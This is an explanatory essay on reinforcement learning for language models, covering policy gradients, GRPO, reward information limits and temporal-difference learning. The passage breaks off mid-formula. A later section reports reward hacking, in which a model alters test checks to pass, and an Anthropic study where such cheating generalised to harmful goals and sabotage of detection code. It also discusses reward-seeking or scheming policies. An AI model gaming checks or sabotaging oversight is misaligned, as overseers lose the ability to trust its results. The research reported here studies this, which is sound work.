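# Reinforcement learning as a form of learning from experience: what it captures and what it leaves out

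## What learning from experience means

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Programs trained this way mastered backgammon, chess and Go by playing against themselves. AI companies now use it to train language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, to do mathematics, write programs and carry out long tasks on a computer.

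Reinforcement learning is one way of learning from experience, but people also learn in other ways. A cook who burns a pan of rice may become a little more careful with heat in general. The same cook may also remember that particular pan a month later, turn the flame down in time to save half the rice, or work out that the left-hand burner runs hot. Researchers disagree, partly over facts and partly over terminology, about how much of this AI systems can do and how much of it they need.

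### A failed upload and a successful one

Suppose a company asks an AI agent (a language model that can use software tools) to publish a software package to an online registry, where other programmers can download it. The registry accepts uploads only with a valid access token, which is like a long password that expires after a set period. The agent builds the package and tries to upload it, but gets an expired-token error. On its second attempt, the agent requests a new token and the upload succeeds.

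The agent's experience in those two attempts consists of what it did, what it then observed, and any reward it received. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025, in *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*, that "You do things, you see what happens", and you learn from that. He contrasted this with human-written text, which shows a system what some person did in a situation but never what follows from the system's own actions. He described experience as a stream of sensation, action and reward that continues throughout life. Reward is only one part of that stream, so the registry's error message would be part of the agent's experience even if nobody scored the attempt.

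A reward is a number that scores an outcome, and training tries to increase it. Here it could be 0 for the failed upload and 1 for the successful one. The reward includes no explanation of the outcome. The information that the token had expired is in the error message, which is an observation. An episode is one attempt at a task from start to finish, including every action and observation, so the example has two episodes.

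The policy is the rule that picks an action in each situation. In a modern agent, the rule is a neural network that usually gives probabilities instead of a single fixed choice. After the error, for example, it might give a 60% chance of requesting a new token and a 30% chance of running the same command again. Researchers write this as π<sub>θ</sub>(a | s), the probability of action *a* in situation *s*. The θ stands for the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that set how strongly its parts influence one another.

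A language model receives the situation as context, meaning the text and other input it can read while producing its next output. The publishing agent's context would hold its instructions, the commands it has run so far and the registry's replies. So one can change what the agent does next in two quite different ways, by altering the weights or by altering only the context.

### How a language model gets its weights

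The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the usual stages of training. In pre-training, developers run the network on billions or trillions of examples, which for a language model are mostly human writing, and adjust the weights so that it predicts the next piece of text better. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In supervised fine-tuning, developers then train the model on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to questions. Reinforcement learning follows, in which the model produces its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The reward may reflect human preferences between answers, or it may come from an automatic check, such as running a program's tests or comparing a final answer with the known one. Researchers call rewards from automatic checks verifiable rewards.

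After that the weights normally stay fixed. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) summarizes the sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Companies collect user feedback and train new versions on it, but they do this separately and release the result as a discrete update. An assistant can greet a user by name without any change to its weights, because the surrounding software looks up the name and places it in the context. The same article describes a hypothetical coding assistant that repeats a mistake after a hundred corrections. This is accurate for frozen weights alone, though adding one line to a file of instructions might well correct the mistake.

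Some deployed models do learn from use. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 podcast interview with Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed, Javed accepted that the weights of Tab, a model from the coding-tool company Cursor, change in response to use. He thought the same was true of Cursor's Composer model. As he understands it, Cursor gathers data from thousands or millions of users and makes one update from the whole batch. He considers this an inefficient way to teach a model something specific, because the update also has to fit everyone else's data. One company's expired token, for example, would have little effect on such an update.

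### Four places to keep a lesson

There are four places where the lesson of the failed upload might end up.

Training on reward can store the lesson in the network's weights. The developer scores both attempts and adjusts the weights so that the actions in the successful one become more probable in similar situations. The lesson can also stay in the current context, where the error message sits a few lines above the agent's next command. If both attempts belong to one session, the agent recovers on its second attempt this way, without any change to the network. Software around the model can also save a record in a file or database and search it when a related task comes up.

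The last option is to update the weights again, but using a different signal, most obviously prediction. A network can learn to forecast the registry's response to a given command, and each actual response corrects the forecast. Researchers call a learned forecast of the consequences of actions a world model. *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, an April 2025 essay by Silver and Sutton, gives the example of a health assistant that predicts how a user's heart rate or sleep would change after it recommends a gym, and that keeps correcting its predictions as data come in. The network can learn this way without ever succeeding at its task, and the failed upload teaches it at least as much as the successful one, because the failure is where its forecast was wrong.

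Suppose the agent has to publish another package the next day.

| Where the lesson sits | What remains the next day |
|---|---|
| Weights, after training on reward | A slightly higher probability of the actions in the successful attempt, such as requesting a new token. No retrievable record of the error or of when it happened. |
| Current context | Both attempts in full, if the session is still open and they still fit. Nothing, if the session has closed. |
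| Store of records | Whatever the agent or its software wrote down, for example "Tuesday: upload refused, token expired, requested a new one". It helps only if a search brings it back into the context. |
| Weights, after training on prediction | A slightly better forecast of the registry's replies: uploading with an old token will probably fail. No retrievable record of Tuesday. |

The word "slightly" appears in both rows about weights because developers train on large numbers of attempts, and one publishing episode would normally change the network very little. Those two rows are hypothetical for most agents now in use, since nobody updates their weights overnight. The next day, a working agent may have an open session or a written record to draw on. If it has neither, it encounters the expired token as if for the first time.

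The four places are connected. A saved record has no effect until it returns to the context, so a store's usefulness depends on how well the search finds relevant records and how well the model uses them. A developer can also train on saved records, which moves a lesson from the store into the weights.

Prediction is listed separately from pre-training, which consists of little else, because the two differ in what the network predicts. Sutton complained to Patel that language models learn to predict what a person would say, not what will happen after the model itself acts. Patel objected that one can ask a model to forecast a user's response. Sutton answered that the model does not change when the forecast turns out wrong. He is right about frozen weights, but a model with the surprising reply in its context may still act differently for the rest of the session. Whether that counts as learning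 depends on how the term is defined.

### Two senses of "reinforcement learning"

"Reinforcement learning" has always referred to both a problem and a set of methods. The problem is to find out, by trial and error, which actions bring the most reward. People who think first of the problem will count any solution to it as reinforcement learning, while those who think first of the methods that train today's language models will mean a particular way of updating a model's weights.

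In a footnote, Silver and Sutton broadly define a reinforcement learning algorithm as one that learns to achieve a goal by trial and error, and add that "Adaptation may happen by any means". Their two examples are updating the weights of a neural network and adapting in context to feedback from the environment. By this definition, the publishing agent has already done some reinforcement learning when it sees the error and requests a new token, even though its weights haven't changed.

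Many other researchers mean only changes to weights that reward drives. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, state this narrow sense formally. Reinforcement learning in their account maximises

J(θ) = E[R(τ)]

by updating θ. Here τ is the record of an episode, R(τ) is the total reward in it (with later rewards possibly counting for less), and E is the average over the episodes that the policy produces. Huai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *TextualRL*, write down nearly the same objective with one letter changed. They maximise J(C), where C is a text of instructions and procedures that the model receives with every task, and they hold θ fixed. They call the result "gradient-free reinforcement learning". The goal is the same in both papers, and the quarrel over the name comes down to which variable one may adjust.

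In *TextualRL*, the agent attempts each task several times. A language model compares the successes with the failures and proposes edits to the instructions, and the system adopts the edited text only if it scores better on a separate set of tasks. For the publishing agent, a plausible edit would tell it to check the token's expiry date before uploading. Averaged over six benchmarks, the method raised GPT-5.5's accuracy by 24.4 percentage points over the same model without such instructions, although the best rival method for writing instructions came within a point of it. Whatever one calls this, reward plays some part in it, because the system rejects edits that score poorly.

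A simpler method is also called reinforcement learning. *Reward Is Enough* (2025) describes giving a language model its previous responses, each with a numerical reward, and asking it to try the task again. The responses improved as the context grew, and the paper concludes that the model was maximising the reward "just like an RL algorithm".

Kwon and colleagues tested that conclusion by showing models their past attempts with the true rewards, with reversed rewards that gave good attempts bad scores, with random rewards, or with no rewards. Performance rose over repeated attempts by nearly the same amount in all four conditions. In a stricter version, the models saw the same five earlier attempts under each condition. Across 360 pairings of a model with a programming task, true rewards led to better performance than both random and reversed rewards in only 14. In another 133, the models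 improved but did no better with true rewards than with false ones, and in the remaining 213 they did not improve at all.

The main effect of showing a model past attempts was that it copied them. When one model saw the attempts without their rewards, 34.3% of the programs it wrote matched a program in the set, compared with 16.3% when it saw no attempts. Adding the true rewards shifted the copying slightly towards the best program and away from the worst, as reinforcement learning would. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the simple arrangement is a case of in-context learning, the long-known tendency of language models to pick up a task from examples in their input.

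This is good evidence that a number in the context need not work the way a reward does in training, but it is weaker evidence about experience in general. The six models were small or mid-sized, with GPT-5-mini among the strongest, and larger ones may make better use of the scores. In the programming tasks, the record of an attempt contained a program and its score but no error message explaining the failure, whereas the publishing agent learns entirely from the error message. However, the study also found that scrambled or corrupted attempts helped about as much as real ones, which counts against the idea that models study their records closely. The study does not apply to systems like *TextualRL*, where selection by reward happens outside the model.

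Sutton has not always used "learning" in the same sense. When an interviewer for Sequoia Capital suggested that today's assistants do learn, because they store memories about users and adapt in context, he replied, "Their weights never change." That is hard to reconcile with the footnote of the year before. Javed offered a way to do so. He said that a model given new context is in a new state, and that it responds differently because it learned during training how to respond to such states. On this view, the model learned earlier and is only applying what it learned to the new context. This position is coherent but narrower than "any means".

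From here on, "reinforcement learning" has the narrow sense of reward-driven changes to weights, except where the text names the broad sense. Because the term has both senses, part of the dispute over whether reinforcement learning is enough is verbal. Two researchers may disagree about whether it includes notes and context, yet agree entirely about what the publishing agent will do on Wednesday morning. Their disagreement is substantive only if one expects a lesson in the context or in a file to substitute for a lesson in the weights, and the other does not.

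## What a reward changes in a policy

Reinforcement learning, in the narrow sense, adjusts a policy's weights from outside according to a score. For language models, the adjustment nearly always follows one of a family of rules called policy gradients. The form of the rule shows much of what reward training keeps or loses from an episode.

Language models produce text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. Below, "token" alone means one of these pieces, not the access token that the publishing agent needs.

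### One update, step by step

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training language models, gives the core of the rule as

Δθ ∝ Ψ<sub>t</sub> ∇<sub>θ</sub> log π<sub>θ</sub>(a<sub>t</sub> | s<sub>t</sub>)

The right-hand factor is the direction of change in the weights that most quickly makes action a<sub>t</sub> more probable in situation s<sub>t</sub>. Ψ<sub>t</sub> is a single number that measures how well things went. A positive Ψ<sub>t</sub> moves the weights in that direction, which makes the action more likely, and a negative one moves them the opposite way.

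Just after the expired-token error, the publishing agent has a 60% chance of requesting a new access token, a 30% chance of running the same command again, and a 10% chance of doing something else. In this simplified example, the weights are three scores, one for each option, which a standard function (the softmax) turns into probabilities. The agent requests a new access token, the upload succeeds, and the reward is 1. With a step size of 0.1, the rule raises the score of the chosen option by 0.1 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.04 and lowers the other two by 0.03 and 0.01. The new probabilities are about 61.5%, 28.7% and 9.8%. Running the same command again has become less likely, although the agent did not try it in this attempt.

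If the agent had already been 99% likely to request a new access token, its score would have risen by only 0.001. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) applies this to long chains of reasoning, where many tokens are nearly certain given the earlier ones. Such tokens can receive little credit or blame for the outcome, so most of the change occurs where the policy could plausibly have chosen a different token.

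The rule follows from the objective of the previous section, J(θ) = E[R(τ)]. The probability of a whole episode is a product of the probability of the starting situation, the probability that the policy gives to each action, and the probability that the environment responds as it did:

p<sub>θ</sub>(τ) = d<sub>0</sub>(s<sub>0</sub>) ∏<sub>t</sub> π<sub>θ</sub>(a<sub>t</sub> | s<sub>t</sub>) p(s<sub>t+1</sub> | s<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>)

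Since the gradient of any probability p equals p times the gradient of log p, the gradient of the average reward is itself an average over episodes, which a developer can estimate by running the policy. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and every term without θ in it then drops out. The starting situation and the environment's responses do not depend on the weights, so only the policy's own terms survive:

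∇<sub>θ</sub>J(θ) = E[ Σ<sub>t</sub> R(τ) ∇<sub>θ</sub> log π<sub>θ</sub>(a<sub>t</sub> | s<sub>t</sub>) ]

This is convenient because nobody needs a model of the registry to train an agent to use it. It also means that the update doesn't train the network to predict the registry's replies. Software for training agents enforces this explicitly. *CriticSearch* (2025), a method for training agents to use a search engine, computes the gradient only on tokens the model wrote and masks out the text the search engine returned. The registry's error message is still part of the situation s<sub>t</sub>, so the agent can learn to request a new access token after a message like that without learning to expect the message.

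With rewards of 0 and 1, the formula changes nothing after a failure and makes every action taken more likely after a success, so learning is very noisy. Developers therefore subtract a baseline, roughly the expected reward, from the actual reward. The difference is called the advantage. Subtracting the baseline doesn't change the average update, because the policy's probabilities must add up to 1, which makes the baseline's effects cancel out on average.

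### Eight attempts at the same task

The methods differ mainly in how they estimate the expected reward. Proximal Policy Optimization, which OpenAI used for the first ChatGPT models, trains a second network, called a value function, to estimate how much reward will follow from a given situation. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes two drawbacks of this approach. The second network is typically about as large as the policy, and it is hard to make accurate at every token when only the last token receives a score.

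DeepSeek's alternative, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, does without the second network. The policy attempts the same task several times, and the average reward of the group is the baseline:

A<sub>i</sub> = (r<sub>i</sub> − mean(r)) / std(r)

Suppose the publishing agent makes eight attempts and two succeed. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each successful attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failed one about −0.58. The eight numbers add up to zero. GRPO then gives every token in an attempt the advantage of the whole attempt. (The full method also limits how far one update can move a token's probability, and penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model.)

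If a successful attempt began with ten minutes of pointless commands, those commands get +1.73 like every other step in it. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, complained in October 2025 that this strengthens every wrong turn on the way to a right answer, and called it "sucking supervision through a straw". The difficulty of working out which steps deserve credit for an outcome is an old one in reinforcement learning, known as the credit assignment problem.

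For a single attempt Karpathy is plainly right, but the group repairs some of the damage. Say that both successes and one failure included a request for a new access token, that the other five failures ran the same command again, and that one success and three failures listed the files in the folder, which made no difference. Adding up the advantages of the attempts that contain each step gives a rough idea of the net push:

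| Step | Successes with it | Failures with it | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request a new access token | 2 | 1 | +2.89 |
| Run the same command again | 0 | 5 | −2.89 |
| List the files | 1 | 3 | 0 |

The useless step cancels out because it was equally common among successes and failures. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) shows more generally that when the only reward is for success at the end and each action has a fixed result, a step's true advantage equals the change it makes in the probability of eventual success. It also shows that group comparisons reproduce this credit on average, without anyone scoring the steps. With only eight attempts, though, chance can distort the credit. If both successes had happened to list the files, listing would have scored +1.73, and only further attempts could have corrected the agent's slight preference for this useless step.

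### When every attempt fails

If all eight attempts fail, every reward is 0, so the mean and every advantage are also 0. The group contributes nothing to the update, even if the registry gave the exact reason for each failure. A group of eight successes also contributes nothing. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) presents this as a kind of automatic curriculum, since learning concentrates on tasks at the limit of the policy's ability. This curriculum is expensive because the developer also pays for the uninformative attempts.

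How often this happens depends on the success rate p and the group size G. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) gives the probability of a group without signal as p<sup>G</sup> + (1 − p)<sup>G</sup>. With eight attempts, that is 10% at a 25% success rate and 92% at a 1% success rate. Larger groups reduce the probability. With 64 attempts, the number DeepSeek used, a task with a 1% success rate gives no signal about 53% of the time. If the policy never succeeds at a task, no group size will produce a signal, and choosing tasks more carefully can only move the effort to other tasks.

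*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a correlation of −0.86, across several stages of training, between the model's performance and the share of problems on which all its attempts failed. Weak models fail more, so one would expect a strong negative correlation even if wasting those attempts did no harm.

### How much a pass or fail can teach

One can put a number on the width of Karpathy's straw. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a policy succeeds with probability p, a pass-or-fail reward carries on average

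H(p) = −p log<sub>2</sub> p − (1 − p) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − p)

bits. That is 0.81 bits at a 25% success rate and about 0.08 bits at 1%. In the second case a success would be a big surprise, worth 6.6 bits, but it comes once in a hundred attempts, and each failure is worth only about 0.015 bits.

Dwarkesh Patel used this formula in a 2025 essay, *bits per sample*, to compare reward with supervised learning, where the model is given the right answer. A right answer to which the model gave probability p carries −log<sub>2</sub> p bits, so the model learns most from it when p is low. In Patel's example, the model has to complete the sentence "The sky is". Supervised training supplies the word "blue" at once, while a model just starting to learn from reward would have to try "halcyon", "serendipity" and other words from a vocabulary of about 100,000 until it found "blue".

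| Success rate | Bits from one pass-or-fail reward | Bits from one right answer | Chance that eight attempts give no signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.08 | 0.01 | 92% |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.8% |
| 25% | 0.81 | 2.0 | 10% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 3.3 | 43% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 6.6 | 92% |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 10.0 | 99% |

The reward is the more informative of the two when the model's success rate is above 50%. Patel argues that a model spends most of its training far below that rate, because each tenfold improvement takes about the same amount of computing.

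Reward compares much worse with pre-training when attempts are long. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, estimated in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) that pre-training offers at most 16 bits per token at the start and about 3 for most of the run. An attempt at a hard reasoning problem took more than 10,000 tokens at the time, and Ord guessed a million for software tasks that take a person an hour or two. In both cases, the reward at the end provides at most one bit. The information available for a given amount of computing therefore falls by a factor of a thousand to a million.

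*LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from the American AI company Thinking Machines, argues that if reward training supplies so little information, a small addition to the network should be able to store all of it. The company's researchers trained a model on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each, or about 320,000 bits at one bit per attempt. They froze the original weights and trained only a low-rank adapter, a pair of thin matrices added to each weight matrix. The smallest adapter had 3 million adjustable numbers and learned as well as the full network did.

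### What the limit applies to

These arguments use the word "information" loosely. *sft v rl* (2025), a blog post written in response to the Thinking Machines article, makes the one-bit limit precise with a short proof for a simple case. The policy makes an attempt without access to the unknown correct answer S, and a checker scores the attempt 1 or 0. Whatever the developer then does with the attempt and the score, the update carries at most one bit about S, because only the score depends on S. People had objected that the update is a list of billions of numbers, and the post responds by comparing that list to a long lever and the reward to the small force on it. The lever determines which weights move, but it adds no information about S.

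So the limit applies to information about what the checker accepts, not to how far the weights move or how much behaviour changes. The proof also assumes that the attempt contains no information about the answer. That is reasonable for a mathematics problem worked in one go, but not for the publishing agent, whose attempt includes the registry's replies. The agent may write down something it read in them, for instance that access tokens expire after 24 hours. If that attempt succeeds, the update makes those words more likely along with the rest, which puts a fact about the registry into the weights. One bit per attempt is therefore not a strict limit in tasks with many observations, although the method does not select such facts for being true or useful.

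Parallel attempts raise the total. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah et al., 2026) puts it at k·H(R) bits for k attempts at a task, or about 6.5 bits for the eight attempts above. The toy model in *sft v rl* gives a lower maximum of log<sub>2</sub>(9), or about 3.2 bits. In that model only one answer is correct, and attempts that end in the same answer must get the same score, so the eight scores carry overlapping information. Publishing a package can succeed in many ways, so the lower figure does not apply to it. In either case, eight attempts take eight times as much compute as one, and the information per token does not improve.

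Rewarding each step could loosen the limit far more. With a pass or fail on each of T tokens, the maximum becomes T bits. *DeepSeekMath* already includes a variant with step rewards, in which a separately trained model scores each reasoning step and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores from that point on. *TRCA* (2026) uses step scores for agents on long tasks, where the scores can rank attempts that all failed. Reliable step scores are hard to get, however. A checker can compare a final answer with the known one, but a partial solution has no known answer to compare against, and a language model acting as judge may be wrong or be tricked.

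A value function also gives credit step by step. If the estimated chance of success rises from 0.25 to 0.80 when the agent requests a new access token, then falls to 0.10 when it mistypes the package's name, the first action gets +0.55 credit and the second −0.70, although the attempt as a whole failed. A value function learns its estimates from earlier rewards, so it has no independent source of knowledge about the task. It can still spread the information in those rewards over the right steps and carry it from one episode to another, which is very useful. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay whose author calls it speculative, reports that value functions and stores of old attempts, both standard in earlier reinforcement learning, have so far done worse with language models than GRPO and its relatives.

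The error message is a better place to look, since it comes from outside the model and costs nothing. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues built a method around it in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). The model writes a program, which crashes with, say, a division by zero on line 73. The method places this message in the context and computes how probable each token of the failed program is now. Tokens that have become less probable in the light of the message get a negative advantage, and those that have become more probable get a positive one:

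A<sub>t</sub> = log [ π<sub>θ</sub>(y<sub>t</sub> | x, f, y<sub>&lt;t</sub>) / π<sub>θ</sub>(y<sub>t</sub> | x, y<sub>&lt;t</sub>) ]

Here x is the task, f is the feedback, and y<sub>&lt;t</sub> is the program up to that point. In effect, the model grades its own program after reading the error. On competitive programming problems, an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 48.8%, against 41.2% with an improved GRPO, and it matched GRPO's final score with a quarter of the attempts. On very hard problems, it could also learn before its first success, which GRPO cannot do. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) has the same aim and trains a model to give first answers closer to those it gives after feedback.

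When every attempt fails, the waste comes from reducing each episode to one number, which training the weights does not require. But the method depends on the model already being able to understand the error message, and Hübotter and colleagues found larger gains with larger models. It is debatable whether the method still counts as reinforcement learning in the narrow sense, because the model learns mostly from the message and hardly at all from the reward.

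### Few bits, well aimed

If reward carries so little information, its success needs explaining. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* points out that a few hundred steps of reward training can take a model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance, which pre-training never does. Its explanation is that most of the bits in pre-training concern things irrelevant to any given task, such as the exact wording of a sentence, whereas the single bit from a reward is entirely about success. Further training on a model's own successful attempts works less well than reward, even though it supplies a signal at every token. Ord similarly concedes that bits differ in value.

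Morris and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model on school mathematics, changing only 13 numbers (26 bytes), and it scored 91%. Supervised training with the same 13 numbers reached 83%. The size of the gain is uncertain because the paper gives the untrained model's score as 76% in one place and 88.2% in another. The average score on six mathematics tests, which is more informative, rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 trained numbers, and to 55.2% when all the weights could change. Even at one bit per attempt, the roughly 90,000 attempts at the school problems provided far more information than 26 bytes can hold.

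Thirteen numbers cannot contain a method for solving equations, so the model must have had most of the ability before training. Morris and colleagues suspect that the pre-training data for this family of models included similar problems.

Other experiments with small adapters gave conflicting results. *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (2025) found that the smallest adapters consistently did worse than somewhat larger ones. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) found nearly the reverse: the smallest adapter scored 79.3%, one 64 times its size scored 73.1%, and one 128 times its size scored 4.7%. If storage space were all that mattered, a larger adapter would do no worse than a smaller one. These differences probably come from the stability of training, and they are weak evidence either way about how many bits a reward delivers.

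Patel has since changed his emphasis. In a 2026 essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he suggests that the low information content may be an advantage, since training on reward changes only the parts of the model that affected the outcome. All of this assumes that the reward measures the right thing, but the reward carries information only about what the checker accepts.

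### The policy need not perceive its reward

In the formula, reward is a number that multiplies a direction, though people often picture it as a treat that the system receives and learns to want. The reward comes after the attempt is over and is not normally part of the situation s<sub>t</sub>, which is the policy's only input. A policy can therefore complete its training without ever receiving a reward as input. Kwon and colleagues wrote rewards into the context, so their experiments tested something quite different from what happens in training.

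In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, compared reward to a chisel that shapes a network by strengthening whatever computation led to the reward. What the resulting policy pursues is a separate question. An agent rewarded for publishing packages might develop a tendency to fix access tokens, please the user, or make the word "success" appear on the screen. Turner thought such an agent was unlikely to come to care mainly about the reward itself. Later that year, in *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, Sam Ringer objected to the everyday wording on the same grounds.

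The argument shows that training does not automatically produce a reward-seeking policy, but it does not show that such a policy is improbable. A language model's training data includes a lot of text about how companies train language models. If the model infers from the context that a checker will score its answer, and acting on that inference raises the score, the update makes both the inference and the action more likely. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) accordingly lists policies that seek reward within the episode as one of several kinds that training might produce. The argument also fits some algorithms better than others. For example, it fits less well for a chess program that searches ahead and picks the move with the best predicted result, because the program uses an estimate of its reward each time it acts.

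### Reward hacking as a learned lesson

An update does not depend on what the developer intended. Suppose two of the eight attempts pass because the agent altered the script that checks the upload. The formula gives them +1.73, the same as if the upload had worked. Researchers call this behavior reward hacking.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied what else a model learns in such a case. They gave a pre-trained model information about some ways of cheating on programming tasks, either in extra training documents or in its instructions. One trick was to end the test program with a code that signals success before any test had run. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on real Anthropic training tasks they knew were open to these tricks, and the model learned to cheat.

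Around the time cheating became common, the model also got worse on tests unrelated to passing programming tasks. It expressed harmful goals in its reasoning and complied with requests from malicious users. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of trials. Training had not rewarded any of these behaviours. Standard safety training on chat-style questions made the model behave well in chats, but much of the bad behaviour in agent tasks remained.

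The researchers then changed the training instructions to say that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated in over 99% of cases, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The reward cannot explain the difference, because the model was getting the same rewards for the same cheating. Turner's account fits well here. On that account, the updates strengthened the computation behind the cheating, which was closer to following instructions when cheating was permitted.

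The researchers gave the model knowledge of the hacks and chose tasks that allowed them, so the study shows what may follow once a model finds a hack and training rewards it, but not how often that happens on its own.

### What is left of an episode

An update adds up the contributions of many attempts, usually hundreds, and applies only the sum. This slightly changes the policy's tendencies, but no one can tell from the weights which attempts caused the change. An agent with a written record, by contrast, can learn from a single event.

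The reward also doesn't show why an attempt succeeded. The new access token may have worked because the old one had expired, or because requesting it reset a faulty connection. The attempt would look the same and earn the same reward in both cases, so the update would be the same. A reward cannot distinguish a solution reached by careful general thinking from one reached by matching the problem to a familiar trick, and whichever the policy produces more often gets strengthened more often. In *bits per sample*, Patel suspects that this explains some of the unevenness of current models.

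A pass-or-fail reward also does nothing to favour remembering things the agent came across that had no bearing on the result. For example, the registry's reply might have mentioned that it would stop accepting large files in March. A person who read that might well remember it when March came. Sutton answers that a proper reinforcement learning agent would learn from all its data, including predictions, and not from the reward alone.

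Patel gives the example of an entrepreneur starting a second company. Whether her first company survived is a single bit of information, and that bit contains very little of what she learned from running it.

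## The case that reinforcement learning is the missing kind of learning

Patel raised a similar case in his interview with Sutton. A founder may wait ten years for her company to pay off, but she learns a great deal about her clients and her trade in the meantime. Sutton again answered that an agent learns from more than its reward.

Sutton shares this outlook with Khurram Javed and David Silver, who helped build the Go program AlphaGo at Google DeepMind. They think current AI systems lack reinforcement learning in the broad sense of acting towards a goal, observing the consequences, and changing in response for as long as the system runs. On this view, even a language model trained extensively with rewards before its release lacks most of this kind of learning.

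### An agent with four parts

Sutton's standard agent has a policy, a value function, a world model and a perception component, which turns the stream of observations into a summary of the agent's current situation.

In the publishing agent, perception might reduce several pages of command output to "package built, access token two days old". The world model would predict that an upload would fail with that token but succeed with a new one. The value function would rate having a new token higher, so the policy would request one. An agent that had seen access tokens expire before could avoid the failed upload instead of recovering from it.

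The reward training described in the last section improves only some of these parts. GRPO adjusts the policy and uses no value function, and software for training agents usually leaves the environment's responses out of the update. Reward training is not designed to improve a language model's world model, although Patel insisted that pre-training already provides a good one, and language models plainly contain a lot of information about how software registries behave.

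### Credit before the game ends

Sutton's remedy for the ten-year wait is temporal-difference learning, which he introduced in 1988. The method corrects a prediction by means of a later prediction, so the agent can learn before the outcome arrives. The correction is

δ<sub>t</sub> = r<sub>t+1</sub> + γV(s<sub>t+1</sub>) − V(s<sub>t</sub>)

V(s) is the value function's estimate for situation s, r is any reward just received, and γ is a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The estimate for the earlier situation then moves by α times δ, a small step towards the later one. The policy-gradient rule can also use δ in place of Ψ.

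The example Sutton gave Patel was chess. Taking an opponent's piece raises the program's estimate of its chance of winning, and this rise immediately reinforces the move. Suppose a win pays 1, a loss pays 0, γ is 1, and the program loses this game:

| Event | Estimated chance of winning afterwards | δ |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the exchange | 0.50 | |
| The program captures a knight | 0.65 | +0.15 |
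| It leaves its queen exposed | 0.30 | −0.35 |
| The game ends in a loss | 0 | −0.30 |

The value function learns from these corrections too. With α at 0.1, its estimate for the position before the capture rises from 0.50 to 0.515. Its estimate for the position after the capture falls from 0.65 to 0.615, because a worse position followed. Over many games, these updates spread the effects of wins and losses from late positions back to early ones.

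Sutton says the founder's case works the same way. Each sign of progress makes success seem more likely, and that increase rewards the steps that led to it. This explains well how she uses her sense of progress, but not where she got it. A chess program can play millions of games, while a founder may start two or three companies in her life, so her belief that a signed contract is good news can hardly come from her own rewards, which take ten years to arrive. She must have taken it from other people or worked it out from what she knows about business.

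### What the agent learns without reward

Patel then asked whether temporal-difference learning could carry enough information for someone starting a new job. Sutton said he was not sure, and turned to the world model, which an agent learns from all its sensations by doing things and seeing what happens. His example was Patel's knowledge of how to travel from California to Edmonton for the interview. The model also has to predict reward, which he called "a small, crucial part" of it.

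If the publishing agent's world model gave the expired-token error a probability of 5%, the error carries about 4.3 bits by the last section's measure of information. A reward of 0 carries only 0.4 bits if the agent had a 25% chance of success. The agent also gets a reply to every command, but a reward only at the end. Many of the extra bits are about unimportant details, such as the time stamp on a reply, so they are less useful than the count suggests. Still, the objection that reward carries too little information applies to training on reward alone, and Sutton's kind of reinforcement learning includes much more.

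An agent with a world model can also plan, by comparing the predicted results of several actions before it takes one. MuZero, built by Silver's group at DeepMind, learned a model of chess, Go and Atari games and planned with it, and Silver and Sutton cite it in their essay. Sutton therefore overstated the case when he told Sequoia Capital that his field has no instance of a system learning a model and then planning with it. Javed immediately narrowed the claim to models built on abstractions that the system discovered. He and Sutton point out that people plan a trip in units like "take a flight" rather than second by second.

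### Training on consequences

In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model can learn from the consequences of its actions without being given a score. They started with expert demonstrations, which pair each situation with the action an expert took there. Ordinary imitation training makes the model more likely to take the expert's action. But the demonstrations don't show what would have followed from a different action, so the model performs poorly once it departs from what the expert did.

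The researchers therefore had the model propose several alternative actions at each step of the demonstrations. They carried out each alternative in the environment and recorded the result, such as an error message or a changed web page. This record can be up to ten times the size of the expert data. They used it in two ways.

In implicit world modelling, the model learns to predict the next state s′ from the situation s and the action a, by minimising

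L(θ) = −Σ log p<sub>θ</sub>(s′ | s, a)

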